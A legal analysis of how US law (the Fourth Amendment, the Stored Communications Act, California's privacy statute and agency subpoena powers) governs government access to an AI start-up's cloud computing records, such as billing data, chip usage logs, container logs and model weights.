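The lead opinion in *Kurtz* said the defendant had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his general, unprotected internet searches. It applied the third-party doctrine because using the internet is voluntary in a way that using a phone is not (Kim, *Pennsylvania Supreme Court (Opinion Announcing the Judgment of the Court)*). Only three of the seven justices took that view. A fourth would have agreed if she had needed to decide the point, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Are There Fourth Amendment Rights in Google Search Terms?* (2025). Chief Justice Todd joined only the result (*Concurring Opinion*, 2025), and Justice Donohue, who dissented, would have found a reasonable expectation of privacy (*Commonwealth of Pennsylvania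 v. John Edward Kurtz*, 2025).

Six months later, *Chatrie* made the lead opinion's distinction between phones and the internet hard to defend, since people carry phones largely to use the internet. But Alito listed Google search histories among the records that remain squarely within the third-party doctrine. The Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* notes that legal challenges to reverse warrants continue.

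*Kurtz* matters more to cloud customers if the government's view wins. If police can get someone's search terms without a warrant, a log of chip temperatures has almost no chance of protection. A ruling that search terms need a warrant may rest on their being a person's own words, which chip readings aren't.

The start-up's better argument is that usage logs, like cell-site records, are generated automatically. Its engineers choose to rent chips, but they don't decide to report the load on a particular chip at a particular time.

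The start-up would also argue that it can't avoid the cloud, because few young companies can buy 4,096 chips and a building to run them in. In a brief supporting Harper, the privacy group PPSA (2025) argued more broadly that people have to store data with other companies to function in modern society. That argument is stronger for email and photographs than for AI training, because more than nine in ten Americans own a smartphone, while very few people ever rent a cluster. To show that popularity tests are unworkable, the *Chatrie* majority asked how such a test would treat a service that is ubiquitous only within one group, and AI developers might be such a group. But the majority based its own reasoning on what ordinary phone users do.

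Contract terms could settle whether the customer shared the data, but courts disagree about how much they matter. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit held that customers kept their expectation of privacy in their emails even though the internet provider had a right to look at them. In *United States v. Bohannon* (2020), a federal trial court held that a man had consented to Microsoft's scan of his cloud folders by accepting its terms. Lu found nothing in the AWS, Microsoft or Google cloud terms saying that the provider would monitor content for the police. But all three companies tell customers that they respond to valid legal demands, and Microsoft gives a subpoena as an example. A customer who has read this may find it harder to argue that the government needs a warrant.

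### Lu's dividing line after Chatrie

Lu argues that the Fourth Amendment does not protect purchases of computing power, usage logs or details of which machines a customer received, but does protect encrypted content. Lu reasons that the rule from *Smith* and the IP-address cases will likely apply to the unprotected records because cloud providers, like phone companies, keep their metrics for routine business purposes.

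However, a routine business purpose isn't enough on its own to deny records Fourth Amendment protection. Wireless carriers keep cell-site records for business reasons too, and the Court protected those records in *Carpenter*. Being separate from content isn't enough either, since cell-site records aren't content. Lu's conclusion about usage logs is probably still right, but the better reason is that they reveal much less about a person's life than location records do.

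*Chatrie* supports Lu's argument about content and may make part of it unnecessary. Much of the Note concerns whether encryption can create a reasonable expectation of privacy. Some commentators compare an encrypted file to a locked briefcase. Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption is more like writing in code or in another language, which had never received Fourth Amendment protection. The Supreme Court majority didn't mention encryption when it compared Location History to users' emails, documents and photographs. The Court wasn't deciding a case about those files, so the passage doesn't bind lower courts, but five justices joined it. Training code and model weights are more like documents than like Location History, so the start-up would have a good claim to a reasonable expectation of privacy in them, encrypted or not.

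Encryption does little to hide usage logs from cloud providers. All three big providers sell confidential computing, which hides a customer's code and training data from them by processing both in a sealed part of the hardware. The provider still has to know which machines the customer is using and for how long in order to bill for them.

*Warshak* gives a clearer way to sort the records. The Sixth Circuit protected emails partly because the internet provider only carried them between other people, whereas the bank in *Miller* was a party to its customers' transactions. A cloud provider only holds the start-up's code, but it is a party to the sale of chip-hours. Under this distinction, the container logs that Crusoe collects are protected because the customer's own program writes them. Applying Lu's categories mechanically could misclassify them as unprotected because they are called logs.

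### Who owns the log?

The start-up could also argue that the government searched its property. Gorsuch accepted this argument for Location History after looking at what Google's contract allowed Chatrie to do with the data. The same exercise gives the start-up a strong claim to its content and a weak one to everything else:

| | Location History | Cloud content | Bill | Usage log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
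| Whose data is it, in the provider's words? | "Your" information | The customer's | Google classes it as "Service Data" | Google classes it as "Service Data" |
| Who can change or delete it? | The user | The customer | Mainly the provider | Crusoe deletes metrics after 30 days; NVIDIA lets customers set the period |
| Who can keep others out? | Google promised to block unauthorised access | The customer can hold the only encryption key | The provider | The provider |

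Harper made a version of this argument and lost. His lawyer cited phrases such as "your account information" in Coinbase's terms, but Lipez distinguished information about Harper from the records Coinbase had generated with it. The court also rejected the idea that Coinbase was merely looking after Harper's papers, because Coinbase had written most of them itself. At the Supreme Court, *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (Sauer, Haungs and colleagues, 2025) likewise described the records as "created and maintained" by the exchange in the question it presented to the justices.

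Gorsuch also relied on the word "your", so the two opinions read similar language differently. But Chatrie could also edit, export and delete his data, and Harper identified no comparable rights over Coinbase's records. A cloud customer is usually closer to Harper's position, because the customer never possessed the provider's meter readings and can hardly claim to have left them with the provider for safekeeping.

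NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence is the best candidate for an exception because the customer decides whether to run it and how long NVIDIA keeps the readings. Cloud customers have much less control over a provider's built-in monitoring. The Fleet Intelligence readings therefore look more like private papers that a customer stores with a company than like billing records.

State law helps only a little. Gorsuch cited decisions from Arkansas and New York that allow people to sue over the wrongful taking of electronic records, and a 2023 Colorado ruling that police interfered with a man's possession of his search history by copying it. None of these decisions determines who owns a meter reading. Lipez wrote that a property claim must come from an independent source, such as state law. A large developer could try to create one by negotiating a contract that makes the logs its confidential property.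 That would improve its position under Gorsuch's approach, which no other justice has adopted.

### Who the customer is

The start-up also has a weaker claim because it is a company. The Supreme Court held in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that the Fourth Amendment protects corporations from unreasonable searches. But in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950) it said that they cannot claim the same right to privacy as individuals, partly because the law gives them special privileges. A company mostly has commercial secrets to protect, rather than personal details such as medical appointments or religious practice.

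Trade secrets get less Fourth Amendment protection than a business might expect. In *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986), environmental inspectors photographed a chemical plant from the air. Dow argued that trade secret law might forbid a competitor from doing this. The Court held that the photographs were not a search and that the law of unfair competition doesn't set the limits of the Fourth Amendment. A court would give the same answer to a start-up that called its usage logs trade secrets.

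A lone researcher who rents eight chips under their own name has a better Fourth Amendment argument. The log may show the researcher's habits, such as when they work, when they stop for the night and when they go away for a week, though it would still be a poor substitute for a phone's location. If the researcher uses one company for cloud computing, email and a phone, the provider may also be able to combine the records. Alito warned that combining records this way would make it harder to distinguish between types of records.

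For a political group, the sensitive information in a usage log may be who took part. If the log names the member who started each job, an agency that obtains it gets a partial membership list. The group would also have a First Amendment claim, because the Supreme Court held in *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958) that a state could not force a civil rights organisation to reveal its members when exposure would deter people from joining.

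The person who needs the protection may be someone other than the customer. Fourth Amendment rights are personal, and Alito repeats in his dissent the rule that a defendant can't rely on someone else's. If prosecutors charged the start-up's founder with fraud, the founder would have to show a personal interest in the company's logs before asking a court to exclude them.

### How likely is protection?

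The odds below are rough judgements about whether a federal appeals court today would hold that the government needs a warrant to get each record from a cloud provider in a criminal investigation.

| Record | Start-up | Lone researcher or political group |
|---|---|---|
| Billing and account records | Under 5% | About 5% |
| Totals of chip-hours | About 5% | About 10% |
| Minute-by-minute hardware readings | About 20% | About 35% |
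| Container logs | About 65% | About 75% |
| Content | About 90% | About 95% |

The estimate for minute-by-minute readings is the least certain. It would rise considerably if researchers showed that such readings reliably reveal a customer's model design on a commercial cloud, because the government could then use them to learn what it would otherwise need a warrant to read. It would fall if the Supreme Court limited *Chatrie* to phones.

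## What must an agency show under the Stored Communications Act?

Under the Stored Communications Act, an agency usually needs a court order or a warrant to get detailed usage logs from a cloud provider, even if the Fourth Amendment doesn't protect those logs. It needs only a subpoena to get the customer's name, payment details and a few other basic facts. The Act covers only certain companies, though, and courts haven't settled which rule applies to some items on a cloud bill.

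*A User's Guide to the Stored Communications Act* (Kerr, 2004) describes the Act as Congress's attempt to fill the gaps that the Fourth Amendment may leave in the protection of data held by internet companies. Section 2703 limits what the government can force a provider to disclose, and section 2702 limits what a provider can disclose voluntarily.

### Which companies does the Act cover?

The Act covers two kinds of service. An electronic communication service, such as email or telephone service, lets people send or receive messages. The U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter* defines a remote computing service as "the provision to the public of computer storage ..." over an electronic network. In the 1980s, customers paid such services to process large amounts of data they couldn't handle themselves. The start-up rents 4,096 chips for much the same reason, so its provider looks like a remote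 computing service.

No court is known to have ruled on whether the Act covers a rented AI cluster. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* describes a 2026 panel at which lawyers thought many AI chatbots were probably both electronic communication services and remote computing services, but admitted that a court could disagree because the definitions are outdated. A rented cluster fits more easily than a chatbot, because the definition of a remote computing service includes processing.

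The Act may cover one of a company's services and not another. Under Kerr's test, coverage depends on the provider's role with respect to a particular copy of a particular communication. Several courts have adopted this test or a similar one. The start-up's rights can therefore depend on how it gets its chips.

The Act probably applies to a bare-metal lease, in which the customer rents whole machines and installs its own software on them, because the customer still reaches the machines over a network and pays for their computing power. The provider could argue that the Act doesn't apply because it is leasing equipment and the customer does the processing. The Act probably wouldn't apply if the provider delivered the machines to the customer's building and kept no connection to them.

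Colocation is more likely to fall outside the Act. The customer owns the chips, and a landlord supplies the building, power, cooling and network cables. The closest ruling is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *In re Petition to Set Aside or Modify Directive* (2022), which concerned a surveillance law that uses both definitions from the Stored Communications Act. The court agreed with a company that one of its services did not make it an electronic communication service provider. The service's description is redacted in the published opinion, but the Brennan Center, citing the New York Times, says the ruling concerned data centres for cloud computing.

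The appeals court also looked only at the service in question, according to emptywheel's *FISC Rules That Redacted Is Not Subject to FISA 702* (2023). Neither fact settles whether a colocation landlord runs a remote computing service, because the government did not rely on that part of the definition. That choice still suggests that the company did not sell remote computing, since a plausible argument that it did would have helped the government win. Congress widened the surveillance law in response to the ruling, but that did not change the definition in the Stored Communications Act.

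If the Act doesn't cover the landlord, it doesn't protect the landlord's records of how much power each tenant draws. An agency could get those records with an ordinary subpoena, or the landlord could hand them over voluntarily.

The Act doesn't protect a developer's own training logs on a private cluster, because the developer isn't selling processing to the public. An agency would serve a subpoena on the developer, who would then know about the demand and could object. If the developer also sells access to a finished model, the Act may cover its customers' prompts, but the training logs would still be unprotected.

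Researchers who use a university's cluster may be less protected than those who rent eight chips commercially. Kerr notes that most university email accounts are not available to the public, and the same is true of many university clusters. The university could therefore hand over a researcher's usage logs without breaking the Act. It is less clear whether a cloud provider serves the public when it builds a cluster for a single developer, although a provider that sells similar services to anyone would have a good argument that it does.

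NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence could be a remote computing service too, because it takes in customers' chip readings over the internet and turns them into graphs. The readings might then count as content, since the customer sent them, even though the same utilisation figure would be a non-content record at the cloud provider. But the Act protects content at a remote computing service only if the provider holds it solely to provide storage or processing and is not allowed to access it to provide other services. If NVIDIA's terms let it use the readings for other services, they may lose this protection.

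In 2024 the California Court of Appeal went further and held that Meta and Snap fell outside the Act because they could access and use their customers' information for their own business. EFF, a digital rights group, asked the California Supreme Court to overrule the decision. This reasoning would apply less strongly to AI cloud providers than to social media companies, because the big cloud providers promise to limit their access to customers' files. A provider that studied its customers' training jobs to improve its own products would be more likely to fall outside the Act. On the text alone, the condition applies only to content, so usage logs should keep their protection either way.

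### What can each kind of legal process reach?

The rules for forced disclosure are in the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*. An agency with a subpoena can get only six categories of basic information:

- the customer's name
- the customer's address
- telephone connection records, or records of session times and durations
- length of service and the types of service used
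- a telephone number, account number or other identifier, including a temporary network address
- the means and source of payment, including card and bank account numbers

For any other non-content record, the agency normally needs a section 2703(d) order or a warrant. To get the order, it must offer "specific and articulable facts" showing reasonable grounds to believe that the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation. A warrant is enough for any record the Act covers.

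Applied to the start-up's file, the rules give these results:

| Item | Least process needed | How settled? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, account number | Subpoena | Clear |
| Card or bank account number | Subpoena | Clear |
| Date the account opened, type of machine rented | Subpoena | Fairly clear |
| Log-in times and IP addresses | Subpoena | Clear |
| Start and end time of each machine | Subpoena or section 2703(d) order | Disputed |
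| Chip-hours and itemised charges | Probably a section 2703(d) order | Disputed |
| Readings of load, temperature and network traffic | Section 2703(d) order | Fairly clear |
| Container logs | Warrant | Likely, but untested |
| Code, training data, model weights | Warrant | Settled in practice |

Most demands are subpoenas, the first level. Amazon's first transparency report, covering January to May 2015, listed 813 subpoenas, 25 search warrants and 13 other court orders, so subpoenas made up about 95% of the total. The figures also cover Amazon's shop, so they may not reflect demands on its cloud business.

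To get a section 2703(d) order, an agency must offer facts that connect the records to a suspected crime. Suppose FBI agents suspect that someone paid for the start-up's chips with a stolen card and used them to attack another company's network. The agents could describe the card, the attack and when it happened, and explain how the logs would help identify the attacker. A general worry that the start-up was training a dangerous model would not be enough unless the facts pointed to a crime.

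The provider can also ask the court to narrow an order that covers an unusually large volume of records or would impose an undue burden. The 354 million readings of a single metric from the start-up's cluster might qualify. If the order stands, the agency generally has to pay the provider's reasonable costs of assembling the records.

### Are chip-hours basic information?

The start-up would argue that the list doesn't cover compute usage, because it includes how a customer pays but doesn't mention how much computing power the customer bought. "Types of service" would include the kind of machine but is unlikely to include how many hours each machine ran.

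An agency would probably rely on the phrase "session times and durations". If each machine's running time is a session, the agency could subpoena records of 4,096 sessions of 1,440 hours each. It could then calculate the total, 5,898,240 chip-hours, even if it couldn't demand that figure directly. The start-up would answer that a session is a connection between a person and a service, such as a log-in. A training run can continue for weeks after everyone has logged out.

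The history of the list helps both sides. Before 2001, it included telephone "toll billing records". Congress replaced that phrase with telephone connection records and session times, and added network addresses and payment details. An agency could argue that session times are the internet version of a phone bill, which lists each call and its length. But the old list used the word "billing" only for telephones, and Congress did not add bills for other services when it rewrote the list.

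The start-up's reading is somewhat better, because the phrase appears beside telephone connection records. There is perhaps a 40% chance that a court would let an agency get chip-hours with a subpoena. In practice, the provider's lawyers usually decide whether a subpoena is enough before a court does. In 2016 Amazon said it answered subpoenas with non-content information, which is a broader category than the list in the Act, but a company policy can't expand what the Act lets a provider disclose.

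The definitions make such disputes hard to avoid. In 2004, Kerr urged Congress to abolish the two categories of provider. A decade later, his *The Next Generation Communications Privacy Act* imagined replacing the entire statute because changes in internet technology had dramatically altered its assumptions.

### Content after Warshak

The Act's description of content fits AI training well. It includes what a customer sends to a remote computing service and what the service's machines create by processing it. The start-up sends its code and training data, and the machines create the model weights and container logs.

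The Act's text allows an agency to get this content without a warrant if it uses a subpoena or a section 2703(d) order and notifies the customer beforehand. The agency can sometimes delay the notice. Investigators used both methods against Steven Warshak, whose business sold dietary supplements. They obtained about 27,000 of his emails and did not tell him until the following year.

In *Warshak*, the Sixth Circuit held that the government needed a warrant for the emails, and that the Act was unconstitutional to the extent that it allowed anything less. The court still let prosecutors use the emails because the investigators had relied on the Act in good faith. The ruling binds federal courts in only four states, but the large providers now insist on a warrant for content nationwide. In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court compared Location History to emails and documents, which strengthens that position.

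Congress has not changed the Act's text to match. Walsh (2021) argued in *Revising Reasonableness in the Cloud* that the Act's standards are still too low, and that courts should require both a warrant and a precise description of the data that officers may take. Even with a warrant, an agency may receive files it can't read if the customer holds the only encryption key.

The start-up might try to get the same protection for hardware readings. The Act defines content as information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication, and the readings might reveal the architecture of the start-up's model. That argument would be hard to win because the provider's own monitoring tools produce the readings.

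### Can a civil regulator get the logs?

Suppose the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) suspects that the start-up misled customers about how it trained its model. The FTC wants the minute-by-minute usage logs, but because the case is civil, it can't get a search warrant, which is issued under the rules of criminal procedure, or a section 2703(d) order, which requires a criminal investigation. With a subpoena, it can get only the basic list. The two remaining options are the customer's consent and a special rule for telemarketing fraud, which covers only names and addresses.

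On a plain reading, then, the FTC can't force the cloud provider to hand over the logs. The Act defines "governmental entity" as any federal, state or local department or agency, so its limits apply to regulators as well as the police.

The history supports this reading. Until 1994, an agency could get every kind of non-content record with a subpoena, and a court order required only relevance to "a legitimate law enforcement inquiry". Congress then removed the subpoena option and, in the same law, tied the order to a criminal investigation. Civil regulators had access before the change, so it would be hard to argue that Congress left them out by accident.

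No court is known to have applied the rule to usage logs. In a related case, *FTC v. Netscape* (2000), a federal trial court in California refused to let the FTC use a pre-trial subpoena in a civil case to get subscriber information, because the Act lists trial subpoenas and the judge would not read that term to cover earlier stages of a lawsuit. In 2013 the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) warned senators that requiring a warrant for all email content would stop the agency from getting it from providers, because the SEC, a civil agency, has no power to seek warrants. The warning was about content, but civil agencies face the same problem with detailed logs.

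The regulator could instead go to the start-up, which can often access the same readings through the provider's dashboard. It could demand the start-up's own copy or ask the start-up to consent to the provider disclosing them. Kerr points out that consent may not be enough, because it is unclear how anyone could enforce it against a provider that still insists on a court order.

Asking the customer for records also warns the customer, but a regulator can reduce the risk of losing them by sending the provider a preservation request, which doesn't need a judge's approval. The provider must then keep its existing records for 90 days, and for another 90 if the agency renews the request. If the provider deletes its readings after 30 days, as Crusoe does, requests on days 30 and 60 would preserve nearly all the logs from the start-up's run. The requests wouldn't give a civil regulator any new power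 to obtain those logs.

Some investigations, such as those into breaches of export controls, can be both civil and criminal, so prosecutors on the criminal side could seek the order that a civil official cannot. Regulators might also try to get the records through a reporting rule, but whether such a rule can override the Act is a separate question.

### What can a provider volunteer?

The Act bars a covered provider from voluntarily giving or selling customer records to any government agency, with exceptions listed in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* (2018). Two of these exceptions could matter for AI training.

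A provider may disclose records when necessary to protect its own rights or property. If the start-up paid with a stolen card or broke into other customers' machines, the provider could report the start-up to the police and give them the relevant logs.

A provider may also disclose records if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. Before Congress loosened this exception in 2006, the provider's belief had to be reasonable and the danger immediate. A provider that found a customer using its chips to design a biological weapon would have a strong case for disclosing the customer's records to the authorities. A very large training run wouldn't justify disclosure by itself, because its size reveals almost nothing about what the model will do.

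The bar on sharing non-content records applies only to disclosures to governments. A provider can give usage logs to a private company without breaking the Act, and that company might then sell them to an agency. For content, the Act restricts disclosure to private parties too.

### Will the customer find out?

An agency that obtains non-content records does not have to notify the customer. It can also ask a court to forbid the provider from doing so. The judge must grant this gag order if there is reason to believe that notice would lead to any of the following:

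- danger to someone's life or safety
- flight from prosecution
- destruction of evidence
- intimidation of witnesses
- serious harm to the investigation or delay to a trial

The Act sets no maximum length for a secrecy order. Microsoft sued the government over this in April 2016, saying it had received 2,576 such orders in 18 months, 1,752 of them with no end date. In October 2017 the Justice Department told prosecutors to limit the orders to a year in most cases, and Microsoft dropped the suit.

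Two months later, the department advised prosecutors to ask a business for its data before going to its cloud provider, if that was practical and wouldn't compromise the investigation. This helps a large company when one of its employees is the suspect, because the company's lawyers can review the demand. It helps the start-up much less if the founder is the suspect, since prosecutors would worry about a tip-off. The policy is only guidance, so a customer can't enforce it in court.

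### Logs on machines abroad

The start-up couldn't avoid the Act by renting chips in Norway. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a provider under US jurisdiction must disclose any covered record in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the record is. Congress passed that law after a federal appeals court agreed with Microsoft in 2016 that a US warrant did not reach emails the company stored in Ireland.

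The CLOUD Act gives providers a special way to object when disclosure would break foreign law. The customer must be neither a US person nor a US resident, and the foreign government must have an agreement with the United States. The objection covers only content, so a provider ordered to disclose a foreign customer's usage logs would have to rely on older and less certain principles of respect between legal systems.

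Under the same agreements, a foreign government can also order a US provider to disclose content or records, and the provider can comply without breaking the Stored Communications Act. Britain and Australia have agreements in force.

### What happens if an agency breaks the Act?

Suppose an agent breaks the Act by getting the start-up's full usage logs with only a subpoena. If prosecutors later charge the founder, the founder can't have the logs excluded from the trial on that ground alone, because the Act doesn't provide that remedy. The founder would need to show a constitutional violation, which would be difficult for most usage logs.

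The start-up could sue the United States for damages if the violation was wilful. The minimum award is $10,000, and a judge decides the case without a jury. The start-up must first present its claim to the agency, within two years of having a reasonable opportunity to discover the violation. It could also sue other parties that broke the Act knowingly or intentionally, with a minimum award of $1,000. A provider that followed the terms of a subpoena or order has a defence.

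These sums are small next to the cost of a 60-day run on 4,096 chips, though a court can award more if the start-up proves larger losses. The bigger obstacle is that the start-up may never learn of the violation, because the agency need not tell it and a gag order may stop the provider from doing so. Kerr also blames the lack of an exclusion remedy for the shortage of court decisions on the Act. Without that remedy, defendants have little reason to argue about what the Act means, which helps explain why it is unsettled whether chip-hours are basic information.

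### California's stricter rule

Unlike the federal Act, California's Electronic Communications Privacy Act (CalECPA), which took effect in 2016, lets a defendant ask a judge to exclude evidence that officers obtained by violating it. In criminal investigations, California agencies generally need a warrant even for non-content records, apart from basic subscriber information. They must also notify the target, although a court can delay the notice.

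CalECPA's protection of chip readings is less clear. It covers information about the use of a communication service, which fits log-in records better than chip temperatures. It also covers information that an electronic device generates, which fits chip readings well. But this second protection doesn't apply when an agency demands the information from the device's authorised possessor. A cloud provider owns its chips and keeps them in its own building, so it is probably the authorised possessor. NVIDIA usually is not, once it has sold the chips. The police might therefore need a warrant to get the readings from NVIDIA but not from the cloud provider.

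CalECPA binds only California's state and local agencies, so it does not restrict the FBI, even when the provider is headquartered in San Francisco. In the Meta and Snap case, the ACLU of Northern California (2025) told the state's supreme court that CalECPA would not adequately protect Californians if the lower court's reading of the federal Act stood.

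## What can agencies get with an administrative subpoena?

A federal agency can use an administrative subpoena to get almost any business record relevant to an investigation Congress has authorised, without asking a judge first. If the agency serves a cloud provider, the Stored Communications Act limits it to basic customer information. The Act doesn't protect the customer's own copy of the records or a chip maker's sales records, so an agency can often avoid the limit by serving someone else.

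### From demand to court order

Every subpoena power comes from a statute, which for export controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its *Enforcement* section lets the Secretary of Commerce "by subpoena require any person" to testify or produce records. An official sends the demand with a deadline, and the company can comply, negotiate a narrower request or refuse.

A company can refuse the subpoena without violating a court order, because no court has issued one. The department then has to ask a federal district court to enforce the subpoena, and the court must give the company notice and a hearing. If the judge orders the company to comply and it still refuses, the judge can punish it for contempt.

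An agency has to show little to win at that hearing. In *Oklahoma Press v. Walling* (1946), newspaper publishers resisted subpoenas from federal wage investigators. The Supreme Court held that the investigators did not need probable cause. Congress must have authorised the investigation for a lawful purpose, the records must be relevant, and the demand must not be too vague or broad. Alito (2018), in *Carpenter v. United States*, called this a settled rule that the Court had followed since 1946.

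An agency needs little suspicion to demand information. In *Morton Salt* (1950), the case that gave companies weaker privacy rights than individuals, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had ordered salt producers to report on how they were obeying an earlier order. The Court said the FTC was entitled to check that companies were obeying the law, even if it was acting only from "official curiosity". *United States v. Powell* (1964), a tax case that courts have applied to other agencies, added that the agency must not already have the information and must have followed the procedures its statute requires.

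A company can also object that a demand is too burdensome, but courts usually want proof that compliance would seriously disrupt its business. That would be hard to prove for usage logs. The start-up's run produced about 354 million readings of each metric, but the provider's staff could probably copy them with a database query.

A company has a better objection if the subpoena is too broad. In *Hale v. Henkel*, the Supreme Court found a subpoena for a company's papers "far too sweeping". A demand for all customer logs since 2020 might fail for the same reason, but one for a single customer's chip counts over 60 days would probably succeed.

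### Which powers could reach compute?

Five kinds of subpoena or similar demand are most likely to matter. An official can issue any of them without a judge's approval.

| Power | Who can receive it | What triggers it | If the recipient refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Any person | Enforcement of the export control law | The Commerce Department asks a court to enforce it |
| Emergency economic powers | Any person with records of a covered transaction | A declared emergency and, usually, a foreign interest in property | The Treasury can impose a penalty |
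| FTC civil investigative demand | Anyone who may have relevant material | A possible unfair or deceptive practice, or antitrust violation | The FTC asks a court to enforce it |
| Criminal administrative subpoena | Usually anyone with relevant records | Particular crimes, such as drug offences or child exploitation | The government asks a court to enforce it |
| Customs summons | Importers, exporters and others with customs records | An inquiry into imports, duties, penalties or customs compliance | The government asks a court to enforce it |

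The export power is the most relevant to AI chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls. Under BIS's *Producing and inspecting records* (2020), officials may first ask for records that the export rules require a company to keep, then issue a subpoena, then go to court. The rule requires companies abroad to produce the records on request.

The export rules generally require companies to keep records of covered transactions for five years. These include contracts, invoices and letters about shipments abroad. A customer in the United States who rents chips in the United States isn't normally exporting anything, so the rules don't usually require the provider to keep that customer's usage logs. But if the logs exist and are relevant, the export statute allows BIS to demand them even though the provider didn't have to keep them.

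In May 2025 BIS said that a cloud provider may need an export licence if it knows that a customer based in China will use the chips to train a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Usage logs could then help prove a violation.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), the basis for most US sanctions, gives the government a broader power to demand information. Once the president declares an emergency over a foreign threat, officials can require any person to keep records of covered transactions, report on them under oath and produce related papers. The Treasury's sanctions office uses this power, and since March 2025 it has required companies to keep sanctions records for ten years. It could ask about the start-up's chips if a sanctioned foreign investor had an interest in the company. If the start-up had only American owners, lenders and customers,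 the Treasury would have little basis for using IEEPA.

The FTC's main tool in consumer protection cases is the civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena but can also require written answers. A commissioner must sign it, and it must describe the suspected conduct. In November 2023 the FTC approved a ten-year resolution that lets it issue these demands in investigations of AI products and services. The recipient usually has 20 days to ask the FTC to withdraw or narrow the demand. The FTC would use this tool to demand training records from the start-up itself.

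Congress has authorized the FBI to use administrative subpoenas in only some kinds of criminal investigation. If someone used a stolen card to rent chips and attack a company's network, prosecutors would normally use a grand jury subpoena instead to get the provider's basic customer records.

Customs summonses are suited to obtaining import records for the many AI chips and servers that come from abroad. An importer has to declare the goods, their origin and their value. The ACLU of the District of Columbia's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in a dispute over a customs summons, sets out two limits in the statute. Only a senior official may issue a summons. The summons can demand only records that customs law requires a company to keep or that the official has probable cause to believe concern banned imports, which usually excludes logs of how heavily a chip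 was used.

### The choice of recipient

An agency using any of these powers must also comply with the Stored Communications Act, which governs which customer records it can get from a covered cloud provider and how. This includes BIS, even though the export statute lets it subpoena "any person". Courts are reluctant to find that Congress repealed a law without saying so, and the export statute's enforcement section doesn't mention the Act, so BIS would probably struggle to argue that the newer export statute overrides it.

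The result depends on whom BIS serves:

| Recipient | What a subpoena can reach |
|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Its own purchase and shipping records, plus basic customer information |
| Start-up | Its bills, its copies of usage logs and its internal training records |
| Chip maker | Sales records, serial numbers and warranty claims |
| Landlord outside the Act | Leases and records of power use |

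The Act might still limit a subpoena for the readings that NVIDIA collects through Fleet Intelligence, but not one for its sales records.

Serving the start-up gives the agency more records but tells the start-up about the investigation. An individual who receives a subpoena may have the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination. Kerr (2018) explains in *Does Carpenter Revolutionize the Law of Subpoenas?* that handing over a record can amount to a statement that the record exists, that the person has it and that it is genuine. A lone researcher could therefore object to producing their own logs, but the start-up could not because companies don't have this right.

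Under the export statute, a researcher who claims the right against self-incrimination would still have to comply with the subpoena. In return, they would get immunity, which stops prosecutors from using the compelled information against them in most criminal cases.

An agency could also use a subpoena to search for unknown customers. The Drug Enforcement Administration used subpoenas to build a bulk database of billions of phone calls, according to Security Boulevard's *How the Supreme Court's "Third Party" Subpoena Doctrine Empowers Governments*. Congress requires the IRS to get a judge's approval before it serves a John Doe summons like the one to Coinbase, but the export statute has no similar requirement.

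BIS could therefore ask a provider to name everyone who rented more than 4,000 chips. The provider could object that the request covers more than names, because the list would also reveal how much each customer had used. That is a good argument under the Stored Communications Act, but no court is known to have ruled on it.

### Does a protected record need a warrant?

*Oklahoma Press* concerned a company's own records. It did not settle whether an agency can subpoena a company for records in which a customer has a reasonable expectation of privacy. The Supreme Court addressed that question in *Carpenter*, where investigators used a court order that resembled a subpoena.

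Alito argued in dissent that an order to produce records is much less intrusive than a search. Officers searching an office may read private papers while looking for the right one, but a company that receives a subpoena looks through its own files. The Court treated searches and orders to produce records alike in *Boyd v. United States* (1886), and Alito said it then spent about 50 years undoing the mistake.

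The majority replied that the Court had never allowed the government to subpoena a third party for records in which a suspect had a reasonable expectation of privacy. If a subpoena were always enough, officials could take private letters or the contents of a phone out of curiosity alone. The majority required a warrant for cell-site records but said that subpoenas would still work "in the overwhelming majority of investigations".

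Alito thought this would make many investigations unworkable. A grand jury uses subpoenas to find out whether there is probable cause, so it often can't show probable cause at the start. He raised the same concern about subpoenas from the FTC, the Securities and Exchange Commission and workplace regulators. He also found it odd that a customer would get more protection than the company that owned the records and had to produce them.

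Lederman (2018), in *Carpenter's Curiosities (and its Potential to Unsettle Longstanding Fourth Amendment Doctrines)*, likewise saw potential for a major change in subpoena law. Kerr expected a small change, and explained the warrant rule as a way to keep the old balance of power. When people kept papers at home, they could invoke the Fifth Amendment against a subpoena. A cloud company can't invoke that right for its customers, so without a warrant requirement, the move to cloud storage would greatly increase the government's power. Kerr added that the ruling shouldn't affect a subpoena served on the suspect.

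The Supreme Court majority in *Chatrie* did not discuss regulators' subpoenas. Whether a subpoena is enough to get a cloud customer's record still depends on whether the customer has a reasonable expectation of privacy in it. The Fourth Amendment probably allows an agency to get a bill with a subpoena. If a court protected minute-by-minute readings, the agency would normally need a warrant to get them from the provider.

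That would affect civil regulators most, since they can't get criminal search warrants. But "unworkable" is too strong, because a regulator could still subpoena the start-up for its own copy. The loss would matter mainly when the start-up had no copy, had destroyed it or couldn't be trusted to produce it honestly.

Courts could also give regulators more room under the rules on administrative searches, which sometimes allow warrantless inspections of closely regulated industries. But in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court counted only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards. It also held that police must give hotels a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker before punishing them for refusing to show their guest registers. A cloud provider facing a penalty for refusing an IEEPA demand could make a similar argument.

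### Will the customer find out?

The Constitution doesn't generally require an agency to tell a customer when it subpoenas a third party. In *SEC v. Jerry T. O'Brien* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the target of a securities investigation had no right to notice of such subpoenas. In 1978, two years after *Miller*, Congress gave individual bank customers a right to notice, with some exceptions, but it has not given cloud customers a similar right for their usage records.

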